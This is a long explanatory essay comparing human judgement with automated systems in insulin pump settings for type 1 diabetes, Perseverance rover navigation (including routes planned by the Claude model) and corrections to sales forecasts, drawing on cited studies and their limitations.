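Royston, Ware and colleagues' *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) looked for the reason in a second analysis of the same group. The median number of meal doses fell from 5.5 a day to 3.7, and the carbohydrate that wearers entered fell from 236 g to 184 g, although growing teenagers were probably not eating less. Families and clinics strengthened the carbohydrate ratios from 0.6 to 1.3 units of insulin per 10 g, but glucose still rose more after reported meals than it had at the start. Royston and colleagues concluded that the ratios had not been strengthened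 enough, or that wearers increasingly underestimated their portions.

Outdated ratios probably explain only part of the decline. The typical rise after a reported meal grew from 2.7 to 3.3 mmol/L, whereas average glucose over the day rose by 2.1 mmol/L. Unreported meals and the loss of the body's own insulin may well have mattered more. Both analyses used only the closed-loop half of a randomised trial, so they had no control group. They also had no food records, and the number of participants with enough data varied from 29 to 42 between periods.

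If people update settings too slowly, an algorithm that updates itself should have an advantage. Pemberton and colleagues compared self-updating systems with systems that rely on people to update the settings, among children at their Birmingham clinic, two-thirds of whom lived in severely deprived circumstances. Over a year, time in range rose by 12 to 15 percentage points in both groups. After statistical adjustment, children with self-updating systems spent about 4 percentage points more of their time in the narrower range of 3.9 to 7.8 mmol/L.

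This was not a randomised comparison, and the self-updating systems also had adjustable targets and uploaded their data automatically, which made it easier for staff to help. Pemberton and colleagues think a skilled team with engaged families might do better with manual settings, because it can respond directly to a growth spurt or a change in the time of day when a child needs most insulin. Families with less time or support might do worse with them.

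### What happened when doctors chose stronger settings

Even an algorithm that updates itself depends on the target people set. The usual recommendation for the MiniMed 780G is its strongest combination of settings, a glucose target of 5.6 mmol/L (100 mg/dL) and an active insulin time of 2 hours. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* (Bassi, Spacco and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 91 children and young adults who switched to these settings at a hospital in Genoa. Four-fifths already had the recommended target, so for most the main change was cutting active insulin time from 3 hours to 2.

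Three months later, average time in range had risen from 71.9% to 75.0%, a gain of about 44 minutes a day. The share of patients meeting all their glucose goals rose from 29.5% to 40%, an increase of nine or ten people. Time below range hardly changed. Total daily insulin stayed the same, but automatic corrections supplied more of it.

The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from extra attention at the clinic. Some patients may also have switched during an unusually bad spell that would have ended anyway. The evidence on safety is weaker than it looks, because the study included only patients who kept the new settings for the full three months, which left out anyone who had frequent lows and switched back. The clinic also didn't offer the change to people it considered at high risk of hypoglycaemia.

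Nally, Sherr and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, enrolled 250 people at 24 US centres to test a new sensor, and lowered the glucose target in steps. After a run-in of about two weeks without automatic corrections, participants spent three weeks with a target of 6.7 mmol/L, then three weeks with a recommended target of 5.6 mmol/L. For the last six or seven weeks, doctors chose the settings they thought best for each person.

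| Stage | Time in range, ages 7–17 | Time in range, adults | Time below range, ages 7–17 | Time below range, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-in | 54.4% | 66.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Target 6.7 mmol/L | 70.3% | 76.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Target 5.6 mmol/L | 72.1% | 80.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Doctor's choice | 71.4% | 80.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Most of the improvement came when participants turned on full automation. Lowering the target was associated with a further gain of 1.8 points in the younger group and 3.8 in adults, but also with slightly more low glucose. Doctors were also shortening active insulin time during these weeks, which may explain part of the further gain.

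Choosing settings individually did not raise the average further. It may have helped some people, and the younger participants were reporting fewer meals by then, which could have hidden a benefit. But the study offers no evidence that tailoring the settings worked better than giving everyone roughly the same strong ones. It had no control group, and several of its authors worked for Medtronic, the pump's maker.

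In the final stage, people on the full recommended settings had 5 to 6 percentage points more time in range than the others. But doctors and patients chose who used those settings, and a doctor is less likely to recommend strong settings to someone who often has low blood sugar.

The same problem affects data on the Omnipod 5. Stimson, Strachan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, studied 353 adults at an Edinburgh clinic. Of these, 61% chose the lowest glucose target, 6.1 mmol/L, and 42% chose an active insulin time below 4 hours. The odds of gaining at least 5 percentage points of time in range were about five times as high with the lowest target, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 15. The study also had no control group.

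Caution about strong settings is common. Bassi and colleagues cite a study by Matejko and colleagues in which only 6.3% of European 780G users outside Poland had the recommended combination of settings. They attribute this mainly to doctors' fear of hypoglycaemia, which they call unfounded. Calling it unfounded goes too far, given the people their own study excluded, but doctors who never revisit a cautious starting setting leave many patients with higher glucose than necessary.

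### One clinic's schedule

The King Faisal Specialist Hospital in Riyadh starts cautiously and then adjusts pump settings often. *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes* (Alsagheir, Bin-Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital moved 100 children aged 2 to 14 from injections to Control-IQ, which does not adjust its own settings.

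Each child first wore a glucose sensor for at least two weeks. Staff used the readings and the child's previous insulin doses to choose the starting background rates, carbohydrate ratios and correction factors. The child and a parent had about four hours of training over three days.

For the first two to four weeks, staff telephoned every week and adjusted the settings using data the family had uploaded. The child came in for a full review at one month. After that, staff reviewed the settings every one to three months, or sooner if the family reported repeated highs or lows.

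The frequent early checks were useful because doses that suited injections did not suit the pump. Over six months, daily insulin fell by 24%, from 0.90 to 0.68 units per kilogram of body weight, and time in range rose from 45.6% to 68.8%. There was no control group, and the children's device, training and follow-up changed at once, so the study can't show how much the schedule contributed. It also included only children with at least six months of follow-up, and even among them, 22% did not follow the clinic's recommendations.

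Such a schedule takes a lot of staff time. The Riyadh clinic looks after about 500 children with type 1 diabetes. If they all used pumps and each needed a 15-minute review every two months, the reviews would take 750 hours a year.

### Software that proposes new settings

Many patients never see a specialist team. Healio (2023) quotes the researcher Shah as saying that the primary care doctors who treat most Americans with type 1 diabetes can't keep up with adjusting pump settings. In his pilot study of 33 people, software chose the first pump settings, then changed them after three days, after seven days and weekly until week 13.

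Software has matched physicians in at least one direct comparison. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises a 2020 trial by Nimri and colleagues, who randomly assigned 108 pump users aged 10 to 21 to dose adjustments from software or from physicians. After six months, the software was non-inferior at keeping glucose in range, and the software group had fewer severe adverse events. The developers have not fully disclosed how the algorithm works, and the trial did not assess how well the software would work in everyday care.

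*Use of a decision support tool and quick start onboarding tool*, a New Zealand study, examined whether specialists would approve the software's advice for the 780G. Each week, 53 people uploaded their pump data. The software fitted a mathematical model of each person's glucose, a "digital twin", to at least 14 days of data. It then proposed an active insulin time and a carbohydrate ratio for each three-hour block of the day.

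Specialists accepted 89% of the proposed ratios in the first eight-week phase. They discussed the rejected ones with Medtronic's engineers, who revised the software, and accepted 99% in the second phase. The specialists could reject a proposal only if they thought it would increase the risk of hypoglycaemia, so they may have accepted settings they would not have chosen themselves.

Average time in range was 72.9% in the first phase and 73.5% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time below range fell from 2.1% to 1.4%, but participants had also changed to a newer sensor between the phases, and there was no control group. The main benefit may be less work for specialists, since approving a proposal should take less time than devising one.

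Another approach lets wearers try out changes on the digital twin before making them. UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026) reports that 72 users of automated pumps did this in a six-month trial, while the system adapted its recommendations to their data. Their time in range rose from 72% to 77%. The trial was randomised, but this rise is a change over time, not a difference between groups, so it doesn't separate the effect of using the twin from that of taking part in the trial.

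*Forecasting accuracy is not enough* argues that researchers should check whether a digital twin responds realistically to insulin and food before anyone uses it to choose treatment. In most people's records, large insulin doses come with large meals, so a model could learn that insulin raises glucose. Such a model might still predict glucose well on ordinary days, but using it to change a dose would be dangerous.

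The controller might eventually make these adjustments without a weekly review. In *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026) retuned a controller using each day's glucose data, which raised time in range by 2% after four weeks and 4% after 17. They tested the method on 100 simulated adults, so its effect on real people is unknown.

People who use insulin do not always follow software's advice. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a randomised trial in people who inject insulin. Participants accepted 79% of the meal doses suggested by a calculator that adapted to them and 94% of those suggested by an ordinary one, and the adaptive calculator did not improve their glucose. They may have refused some doses because they distrusted the calculator and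 others because they knew facts it lacked.

All these tools learn from past data, but the wearer often knows when the next two weeks will be different. If a teenager has had flu for two weeks, software may propose stronger settings just as she recovers and needs less insulin. The same could happen at the end of a school holiday or a course of steroids. A doctor who asks about such events before approving a change can add information missing from the uploaded data.

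### When to leave automatic mode

No setting will make automatic mode safe if the sensor is badly wrong or the insulin isn't reaching the body. Clinics commonly tell wearers to take over in these cases and when they have raised ketones, the acids that build up when the body has too little insulin. The instructions depend on the pump and the patient.

An infusion set is the thin tube that carries insulin from the pump to a short cannula under the skin. When it fails, insulin stops reaching the body. If the cannula slips out, the pump may keep recording doses that are leaking into the wearer's clothes. As glucose rises, the controller increases the dose, but that insulin leaks out too. Because pumps use fast-acting insulin, ketones can start to build up within hours.

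The wearer can feel a damp patch, find a bent cannula or test for ketones. The usual advice is then to inject insulin with a pen or syringe, fit a new set and stay out of automatic mode for several hours. The controller's record includes the insulin that leaked, so the controller could give too little, but omits the injection, so it could also give too much. One participant in the New Zealand study developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of ketones, after an infusion site failed. In Riyadh, three of the 100 children developed it because of technical problems.

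Ketones can also rise while glucose looks normal. Someone with a stomach infection who can't keep food down may have low glucose, and the controller responds by cutting insulin. But the body still needs insulin to stop making ketones, so the wearer may need sugar and insulin together. Detecting the rise takes a ketone test, because the sensor measures only glucose. Anyone who is vomiting and has raised ketones needs urgent medical advice.

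A faulty sensor can be dangerous even when the infusion set works. If the sensor reads 12 mmol/L when the true level is 5, a pump with a target of 5.6 and a correction factor of 2.8 would calculate a correction of about 2.3 units. That is enough to lower glucose by 6.4 mmol/L and cause severe hypoglycaemia. A wearer who feels well and doubts the reading can check it with a finger-prick test. If the two results differ widely, she should stop automatic dosing until she has replaced the sensor or its readings are accurate again.

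Leaving automatic mode when nothing is wrong also has a downside. In Edinburgh, time in range rose by 9 percentage points among people who spent less than 90% of their time in full automatic mode, compared with 16 among the others. However, people who were struggling for other reasons may also have left automatic mode more often. An earlier Medtronic pump, the 670G, forced users out of automatic mode so often that some gave up the pump. In the last weeks of Nally and colleagues' study, exits from automatic mode averaged 0.9 a week in the younger group and 0.6 in adults. About a third of these exits happened because a sensor had expired or was updating, or because the user had switched automatic mode off.

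Wearers can also come to harm once they are dosing by hand. One adult in that study gave himself three injections without checking his glucose while disconnected from his pump, and was found unresponsive. Another did not replace an expired sensor for about 12 hours and developed ketoacidosis. Both recovered.

Outside automatic mode, a pump can fall back on background rates that somebody programmed earlier. In CamAPS FX these rates have no effect while the algorithm is running, so nobody will notice if they are out of date. Among the newly diagnosed young people, background insulin more than tripled in four years. After such an increase, a teenager whose backup rates still dated from diagnosis would get less than a third of the background insulin he needed if the pump left automatic mode, for example because his sensor had failed.

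## Mars rovers: choosing when the rover should navigate for itself

Unlike the wearer of an insulin pump, who can take over from it at any moment, a driver on Earth can't take over from a Mars rover in the middle of a drive. Mars is on average about 225 million km away, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about 12 and a half minutes each way. If the driver saw a boulder on her screen, the picture would already be that old, and her command to stop would take just as long to arrive. A rover moving at 4.2 cm a second, Perseverance's top speed, would travel about 63 m between sending the picture and receiving the command.

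NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates the Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 and has been collecting rock samples there and beyond the crater's rim. The engineers who write its driving commands, called rover planners, plan each route in advance and see the result after the drive. A stopped rover doesn't block anyone, and the planners have hours to decide, unlike a robotaxi company deciding whether to suspend service in a storm.

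### Planning a day's drive

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team planned a fast 5 km drive across the crater floor in March and April 2022. Weeks ahead, planners and scientists drew a route on images taken from orbit, in which each pixel covers 30 to 60 cm. Such images show crater rims, dunes and outcrops, but not a rock the size of a football.

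On the day of a drive, planners work from pictures that the rover took where it last stopped. They turn these into a three-dimensional model of the nearby ground and usually draw the first stretch of the route themselves, up to about 30 m. Beyond that, they place waypoints for the rover to pass through, no more than about 120 m apart. The rover finds its own way between them. The planners simulate the drive, check the commands and send them to Mars.

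The rover can drive for only part of a Martian day, or sol, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Its motors have to warm up in the morning, low sun spoils its camera images, and it generally has to stand still to communicate. During the 2022 dash, planners never had more than four and a quarter hours of driving to plan in one sol.

After the drive, the rover sends back its position, a record of any faults and new pictures. An analyst checks what ended the drive, whether all six wheels are on the ground and whether any hazards are close by, then gives a "go" or "no-go" for the next drive. Sometimes the data arrive too late for the planning shift. On the last sols of the dash, the planners twice added to the route without seeing the previous sol's result. The rover covered 700 m in three sols that way.

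### How the rover finds a path

Perseverance takes a pair of pictures with its navigation cameras about once a metre. Differences between the left and right pictures show how far away each point is, and the software uses these distances to build a height map of the ground. It also compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has moved, a method called visual odometry. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover 10 m but the rover has moved only 4 m, the slip is 60%.

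The navigation software, ENav, looks up to 15 m ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). It generates many candidate paths and ranks them by criteria such as travel time and roughness. The news digest *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) puts the number of candidates at about 1,700.

The software then checks the best-ranked paths for safety. For each path, it estimates the highest and lowest position that each wheel could take and assumes the worst combination, according to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021). It rejects the path if that combination would tilt the rover too far or bring its underside too close to a rock. If all the best-ranked paths fail, it checks the rest of the list, which takes much longer.

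The check has to be quick because the rover's main processors run at only 133 MHz. In tests for *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), the check took 11 microseconds per rover position on a small test computer. The simpler method behind the earlier rovers' navigation took 26 to 68 microseconds and gave less information. A dedicated image-processing computer also lets Perseverance work out its next move while driving, whereas Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity had to pause for about two minutes at each step. When no path passes the check, Perseverance stops and waits for instructions from Earth.

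The software also has to allow for slip before it happens. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes a table stored on the rover that gives the expected slip at each angle of tilt. The software uses this table to draw a box around all the places where a wheel might end up after about a metre of driving, and the box is bigger when the expected slip is greater. Suppose a sharp rock lies 30 cm to the side of a wheel's path. A box that reaches 20 cm to each side leaves the rock out, but one that reaches 40 cm includes it, so the software may reject a path that it would have accepted on firmer ground.

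The table averages over many kinds of ground, and the height map can't correct for this because loose sand and firm soil of the same shape produce the same map. The rover can measure how slippery a patch is only by driving on it.

### Forbidden zones and a weekend drive

Planners therefore mark sand themselves. NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive*, written by JPL's Vandi Verma, explains that they draw "keep-out zones" around hazards the rover can't detect, and that its software steers around these zones as it would around a boulder. Planners can also draw keep-in zones that the rover must not leave. Like a meal report to an insulin pump, a zone is side information that the machine can use. But planners enter it before the drive and can't correct it on the way.

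A keep-out zone protects the rover only if the rover's estimate of its own position is accurate. Small errors add up as it drives, so the software tracks how large the total error could be and enlarges every zone by that amount. Suppose a safe corridor 20 m wide runs between two zones, and the possible error grows by 2 m for every 100 m driven. Both zones expand into the corridor, so it narrows by 4 m per 100 m. If the rover needs a gap of 3 m, the corridor becomes too narrow after 425 m.

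Rankin and colleagues describe a plan for the weekend of 18 to 20 March 2022 that covered three sols because nobody would send new commands until Monday. The route led between two craters, and planners had put keep-out zones over both rims so that the rover would not drive into either crater. It drove 241 m on Friday, until the Sun was too low, and 215 m on Saturday, until it had to stop for a communication pass. On Sunday it drove only 14 m. The keep-out zones had grown as its position became less certain, and they now covered the whole gap between the craters, so the software found no path.

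The planners had predicted this stop and sent the plan anyway. This was sensible because the rover would otherwise have stood idle for part of the weekend. The new pictures let them work out exactly where the rover was, confirm the positions of the rims and reset the uncertainty to zero. On the Monday the rover drove 245 m.

The drive was safe because the software combined people's knowledge of where the craters were with the rover's running estimate of how far it might have drifted. Over the weekend, the rover's position estimate became too inaccurate to rely on, and at that time only people could correct it.

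The rover can now do this job too. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2 February 2026, after a 159 m drive, Perseverance matched its own pictures to an orbital map stored on board. The first attempt failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical answers, and the software accepted the new position. Matching reduces the uncertainty in the rover's position to the accuracy of the map, typically 1 to 2 m, so the 20 m corridor in the example would still be at least 16 m wide.

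### Who chooses the path

For each stretch of a drive, planners decide whether to draw the exact path or let the rover find its own. Maimone and colleagues report the distance driven in each mode up to December 2025. The modes in the table account for nearly all of the 42.3 km that planners had commanded by then.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Maps the ground and steers round hazards and keep-out zones | 31.9 km | 75% |
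| Guarded | Follows the planners' path but stops before a hazard | 0.3 km | 1% |
| Unguarded | Follows the planners' path without using a terrain map | 9.9 km | 23% |

NASA and JPL usually give a higher figure for automatic driving, more than 90%. Verma and colleagues explain that this figure includes the automatic and guarded modes, plus stretches on which the rover built a terrain map but still followed the planners' path. Those stretches made up 15% of the distance by September 2024. The rover has therefore assessed the ground on about nine-tenths of its journey and chosen its own path on three-quarters.

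Both shares are far above those of earlier rovers. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the team, reports that automatic navigation evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km driven in the first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated this way was 2.4 km, which the rover Opportunity accumulated over 14 years. On 11 October 2026 Perseverance also passed Opportunity's total driving distance, reaching 45.22 km, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Its longest drive in one sol is 411.7 m, of which it navigated 403 m by itself.

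Planners also choose routes to suit the software. In 2022 they sent the rover 4.8 km around the edge of Séítah, a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops, instead of about 2.4 km straight across it. They expected to cover 200 to 250 m a sol on open ground, so the longer route would need about 19 to 24 sols of driving. In Séítah they expected many sols of less than 50 m, and at 50 m a sol the shorter route would have taken 48 sols. They forecast 22 drives averaging 218 m for the longer route, and it took 24 averaging 201 m. The forecast was good, especially as an unexpected computer restart cut one drive short.

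Their judgements of individual patches of ground have been less reliable. They worried about a few sand ripples near the 2022 route, but the rover drove around some and over others with very little slip. They expected a later area with many boulders to be hard for automatic navigation, but it was fairly simple.

In March 2024, the rover entered rocky ground where the software repeatedly found no path. For two months people planned the drives, and each sol the rover went only as far as they could see was safe. They got it through, but the 35 drives in that period averaged 43 m, compared with 130 m for the mission's automatic drives.

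### Resetting the limits

The software had failed there partly because its settings were too cautious. Engineers had chosen them before anyone had driven the rover on Mars, and for three years, on mostly flat ground, the caution had caused few problems. A team of planners, analysts and the software's original developers then reviewed the settings and found, for example, that the rover needed 5 cm less clearance under its belly than it had been keeping. Verma and colleagues list the main changes.

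| Limit | Earlier setting | Later setting |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest tilt the software may plan for | 16° | 20° from April 2024, 24° from August 2024 |
| Clearance under the belly | 25 cm | 20 cm |
| Slip at which an automatic drive stops | 60% | Up to 80%, from autumn 2024 |
| Tilt at which the rover stops itself | 25° | 25° |

The tilt check in the last row made the planning limit in the first row safer to raise. The rover compares its measured tilt with the 25° limit eight times a second and stops if the tilt exceeds that limit. Raising the planning limit to 24° let the software consider steeper paths without changing this check. It also cut the margin between the two limits from 9° to 1°, so a wheel riding up on a small stone could end a drive. Before making the change, engineers ran thousands of simulated drives to see whether the rover would still behave safely.

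The rover's first two drives up towards the crater rim, in August 2024, stopped short because the slope exceeded the software's tilt limit. After engineers raised the limit to 24°, the rover did not stop for lack of a path again in the weeks that Verma and colleagues cover. But four of the next five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because the wheels slipped too much on the ground that the higher limit let the rover reach.

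Planners responded by replacing the single average slip table with a set of tables. They identify a stretch of similar ground, let the rover drive on it, and use the slip it measures to select the table that fits best. Where the ground is firmer than average, the wheel boxes shrink and the software rejects fewer safe paths. Where it is looser, planners can raise the slip limit, because the software already accounts for the wheels sliding. The rover still advances at 80% slip, but it moves only 2 m for every 10 m of wheel travel, half as far as at 60%.

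In late 2024 the rover was crossing ground so smooth and uniform that visual odometry could find nothing to track, and two drives stopped for that reason. One 75 m stretch produced 42% of the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025. Maimone and colleagues write that for the next drive, planners disabled the usual protective response to these failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 m.

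They thought this was safe for two reasons. The rover's mechanical design lets it free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving, and the ground on the previous drives had been firm. Both reasons were specific facts that bore directly on the danger, much more like Meehl's broken leg than a general feeling that the drive would be fine. The failures continued for the first 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more to see.

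### The slope that looked easy

Planners can misjudge terrain even when they are confident. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. In autumn 2024 planners made a similar but less serious misjudgement with Perseverance on a slope called Summerland Trail, and the rover came through it.

The slope rose at 15 to 20°, within the new limits, but the soil was far looser than the route planners expected and gave the wheels very little grip. Drives repeatedly stopped because of slip, even with higher limits in place. Maimone and colleagues recall that the planners had thought the slope would be simple because it was only moderately steep and looked very much like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had already crossed.

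Before the climb, neither the planners nor the software had crucial information on how well the soil held together. The first good evidence of that came from the wheels. The height map showed an acceptable slope. The planners also had pictures and years of experience, but their experience misled them because this soil looked like soil that had caused no trouble before.

People then made better use of that evidence than the software could. They noticed rocks poking through on the northern side of the hill and thought the ground there might be less slippery. They drove the rover across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once to reach that side, and from there it climbed to the top. The ascent took about three weeks. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of around 20°, so 10 m of wheel travel gained less than 60 cm, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock.

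Because of the slip limit, the mistake at Summerland Trail did little harm. Each time the rover stopped early, the team lost part of a sol but learned something about the soil. The threshold rule from the robotaxi and pump examples supports a cautious limit. If a needless stop wastes one sol, and getting stuck would end a mission with 1,500 sols still to run, the rover should carry on only while its chance of getting stuck is below 1 in 1,501. No planner can judge a chance that small from a picture, so it is better to let the rover measure its slip and stop if it exceeds the limit.

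### Routes planned by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints placed by Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic. Human planners normally do this work using orbital images. According to JPL, Claude analysed high-resolution orbital images and slope data, identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints.

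Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from their years of driving the rover. The model joined 10 m segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

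NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that on 10 December the rover's human drivers determined the first part of the route from pictures taken on the ground. JPL's announcement therefore went too far in describing the route as created without the input of human route planners. Automatic navigation still chose the exact path between waypoints, but only inside keep-in zones.

The drivers also made small changes to Claude's plan. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided it more finely than Claude had, because pictures from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit. Anthropic says that Claude had not seen the ground pictures, but JPL announced that it used the same imagery as human planners. If Anthropic is right, the drivers were correcting for pictures Claude lacked, so the change tells us little about how well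 Claude judges sand. Supplying the pictures might have made the correction unnecessary.

The drives show that a model can read orbital maps, place sensible waypoints and write valid commands, at least when experts have written down much of what they know. They are weak evidence of reliability, because even if one AI-planned route in ten led to serious trouble, two in a row would still succeed 81% of the time. Neither JPL nor Anthropic published a human plan for the same ground to compare with the model's. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reported the engineers' estimate that the method would halve route-planning time. collectSPACE's report on the distance record ten months later credits automatic navigation and mentions no further AI-planned routes.

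Researchers are working on other parts of the planners' job. *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses an image-interpreting model to judge how complex the terrain is and switch to a suitable way of navigating. Planners now make that choice for each stretch. The paper reports a 79.5% gain in efficiency over a system that always drives cautiously. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses such a model to score every point in a camera image for how easily a rover could cross it, so that the rover slows down or turns aside for ground that resembles loose sand. The researchers tested the method on a physical rover on Earth and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers.

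That could replace many of the keep-out zones that people now draw around sand. It probably would not have helped at Summerland Trail. The soil there looked harmless to people who had studied Martian ground for years, and a model that judges by appearance would have relied on the same misleading images. A system that also learned from its own wheel slip might have changed course sooner than the planners did, because it would not have had to wait until the next sol for instructions.

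## Sales forecasts and stock orders: correcting a model with local knowledge

No two of Perseverance's routes are alike, so it is hard to count how often its planners' judgement beats the software's. Corrections to sales forecasts are much easier to judge, because a large company makes thousands of forecasts a month, can keep both the software's figure and the person's correction, and finds out within weeks which was closer.

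### From past sales to a stock order

Forecasting software usually treats each product separately and works from its past sales. A common method, exponential smoothing, moves the last forecast part of the way towards what customers bought. If the forecast was 100 units, the shop sold 120 and the smoothing setting is 0.2, the next forecast is 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 104. More elaborate versions also allow for trends and seasons.

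A second calculation turns the forecast into an order. Suppose the shop orders every week and deliveries take two weeks. Today's order has to last until next week's order arrives, three weeks from now, so the shop needs 3 × 104 = 312 units. It also wants a reserve (safety stock) of 60 units in case sales run high. With 200 units on the shelf or on the way, it orders 172. If the forecast is 10 units a week too low, the order is 30 units too small.

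Past sales don't reflect a promotion that the marketing department approved yesterday. A shop manager may know that a festival will fill the street on Saturday, that the rival across the road is closing, or that a competing brand's supplier has run out of stock. She may also know that a past sales figure is misleading. If the shop sold only 60 units because the shelf was empty by Thursday, the software will cut its forecast from 100 to 92, even though demand hasn't fallen.

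Many companies therefore employ demand planners, who review the software's forecasts and change some of them, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production.

### Sixty thousand forecasts from four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts to find out whether planners' changes to the software's figures help. The forecasts came from a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer, all based in Britain. For each forecast, the researchers had the software's figure, the final figure and the actual sales. According to an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer's planners changed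 only 8% in one product group and 14% in another.

The main measure was the absolute percentage error. If the company sells 100 units, forecasts of 120 and 80 are both off by 20%. The researchers reported the average error after removing the most extreme 2% of values, and the median, which a few huge mistakes can't distort.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Average error: software | Average error: after the change | Median error: software | Median error: after the change |
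|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward changes to the forecasts helped everywhere. At the manufacturers, upward changes raised the average error but lowered the median, which suggests that most did little harm or some good, while a few made the forecasts much worse.

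Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that planners' upward and downward changes together lowered the manufacturers' average forecast error by 3.6 percentage points. They add that banning upward changes would have increased the gain to over 20 points. That figure seems to cover only the downward changes. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the gain would be about 9 points, still two and a half times what the companies achieved.

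The error measure exaggerates the difference between upward and downward adjustments because it divides each error by actual sales. Forecasting 200 when sales are 100 counts as a 100% error, but forecasting 100 when sales are 200 counts as only 50%. A badly wrong upward adjustment can therefore add more to the average error than a badly wrong downward one.

Counting how often planners moved a forecast in the wrong direction avoids this problem, and upward changes still come out worse. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, sales were below the software's original figure 34% of the time. When they lowered one, sales exceeded it 28% of the time. For the retailer the figures were 51% and 21%, so its planners' upward changes were in the right direction about as often as chance.

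Larger changes were more reliable. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners may have to justify a large change to senior managers, so they make one only when they have good information.

The researchers conclude that small changes are generally a waste of time, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. The 2009 paper found that small changes often made forecasts worse. In the 2006 version, however, the researchers used later data to test a ban on small changes. Cancelling the smaller half of the changes increased the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward changes and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Many small downward changes had been in the right direction but did not go far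 enough, though they may still not have been worth the planners' time.

### Why planners raised forecasts too often

Fildes and Goodwin favour optimism as the explanation. Planners hear about a promotion from the people running it, who expect it to succeed. Events that will reduce sales, such as the loss of a customer, have no such supporters in the company.

The researchers checked whether planners had simply expected promotions to take effect sooner than they did. If so, a change in the wrong direction one month should usually have been followed by a correct one the next. But 33% of the manufacturers' changes in the period after a wrong one were also wrong, about the same as their usual rate of 32%.

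Planners also changed forecasts when they had no new information. Fildes and Goodwin say forecasters made some of the smallest changes to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they get tired. The pharmaceutical company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time.

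This habit is hard to break because people are good at finding reasons for random movements. A forecaster might say that sales rose because customers stocked up before a price increase, and that they had not risen the year before because interest rates were high. Laboratory work by Lim and O'Connor, cited in the 2006 paper, found that people kept making unnecessary changes even when a display showed that the changes were costing them money.

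Some changes only made up for poor software. For the retailer's products, repeating the latest sales figure gave a more accurate forecast on average than the software did. None of the four companies had tuned its forecasting method properly, and one never used data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different". A planner who corrects a badly tuned forecast may improve it without knowing anything special about next month, and better software would make her correction unnecessary.

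The retailer's results were also poor because its planners often weren't trying to predict the most likely sales. They might raise a forecast from 500 units to 550 because 550 would be enough for all but the busiest weeks. That is a reasonable way to choose a stock level, but it makes the forecast too high.

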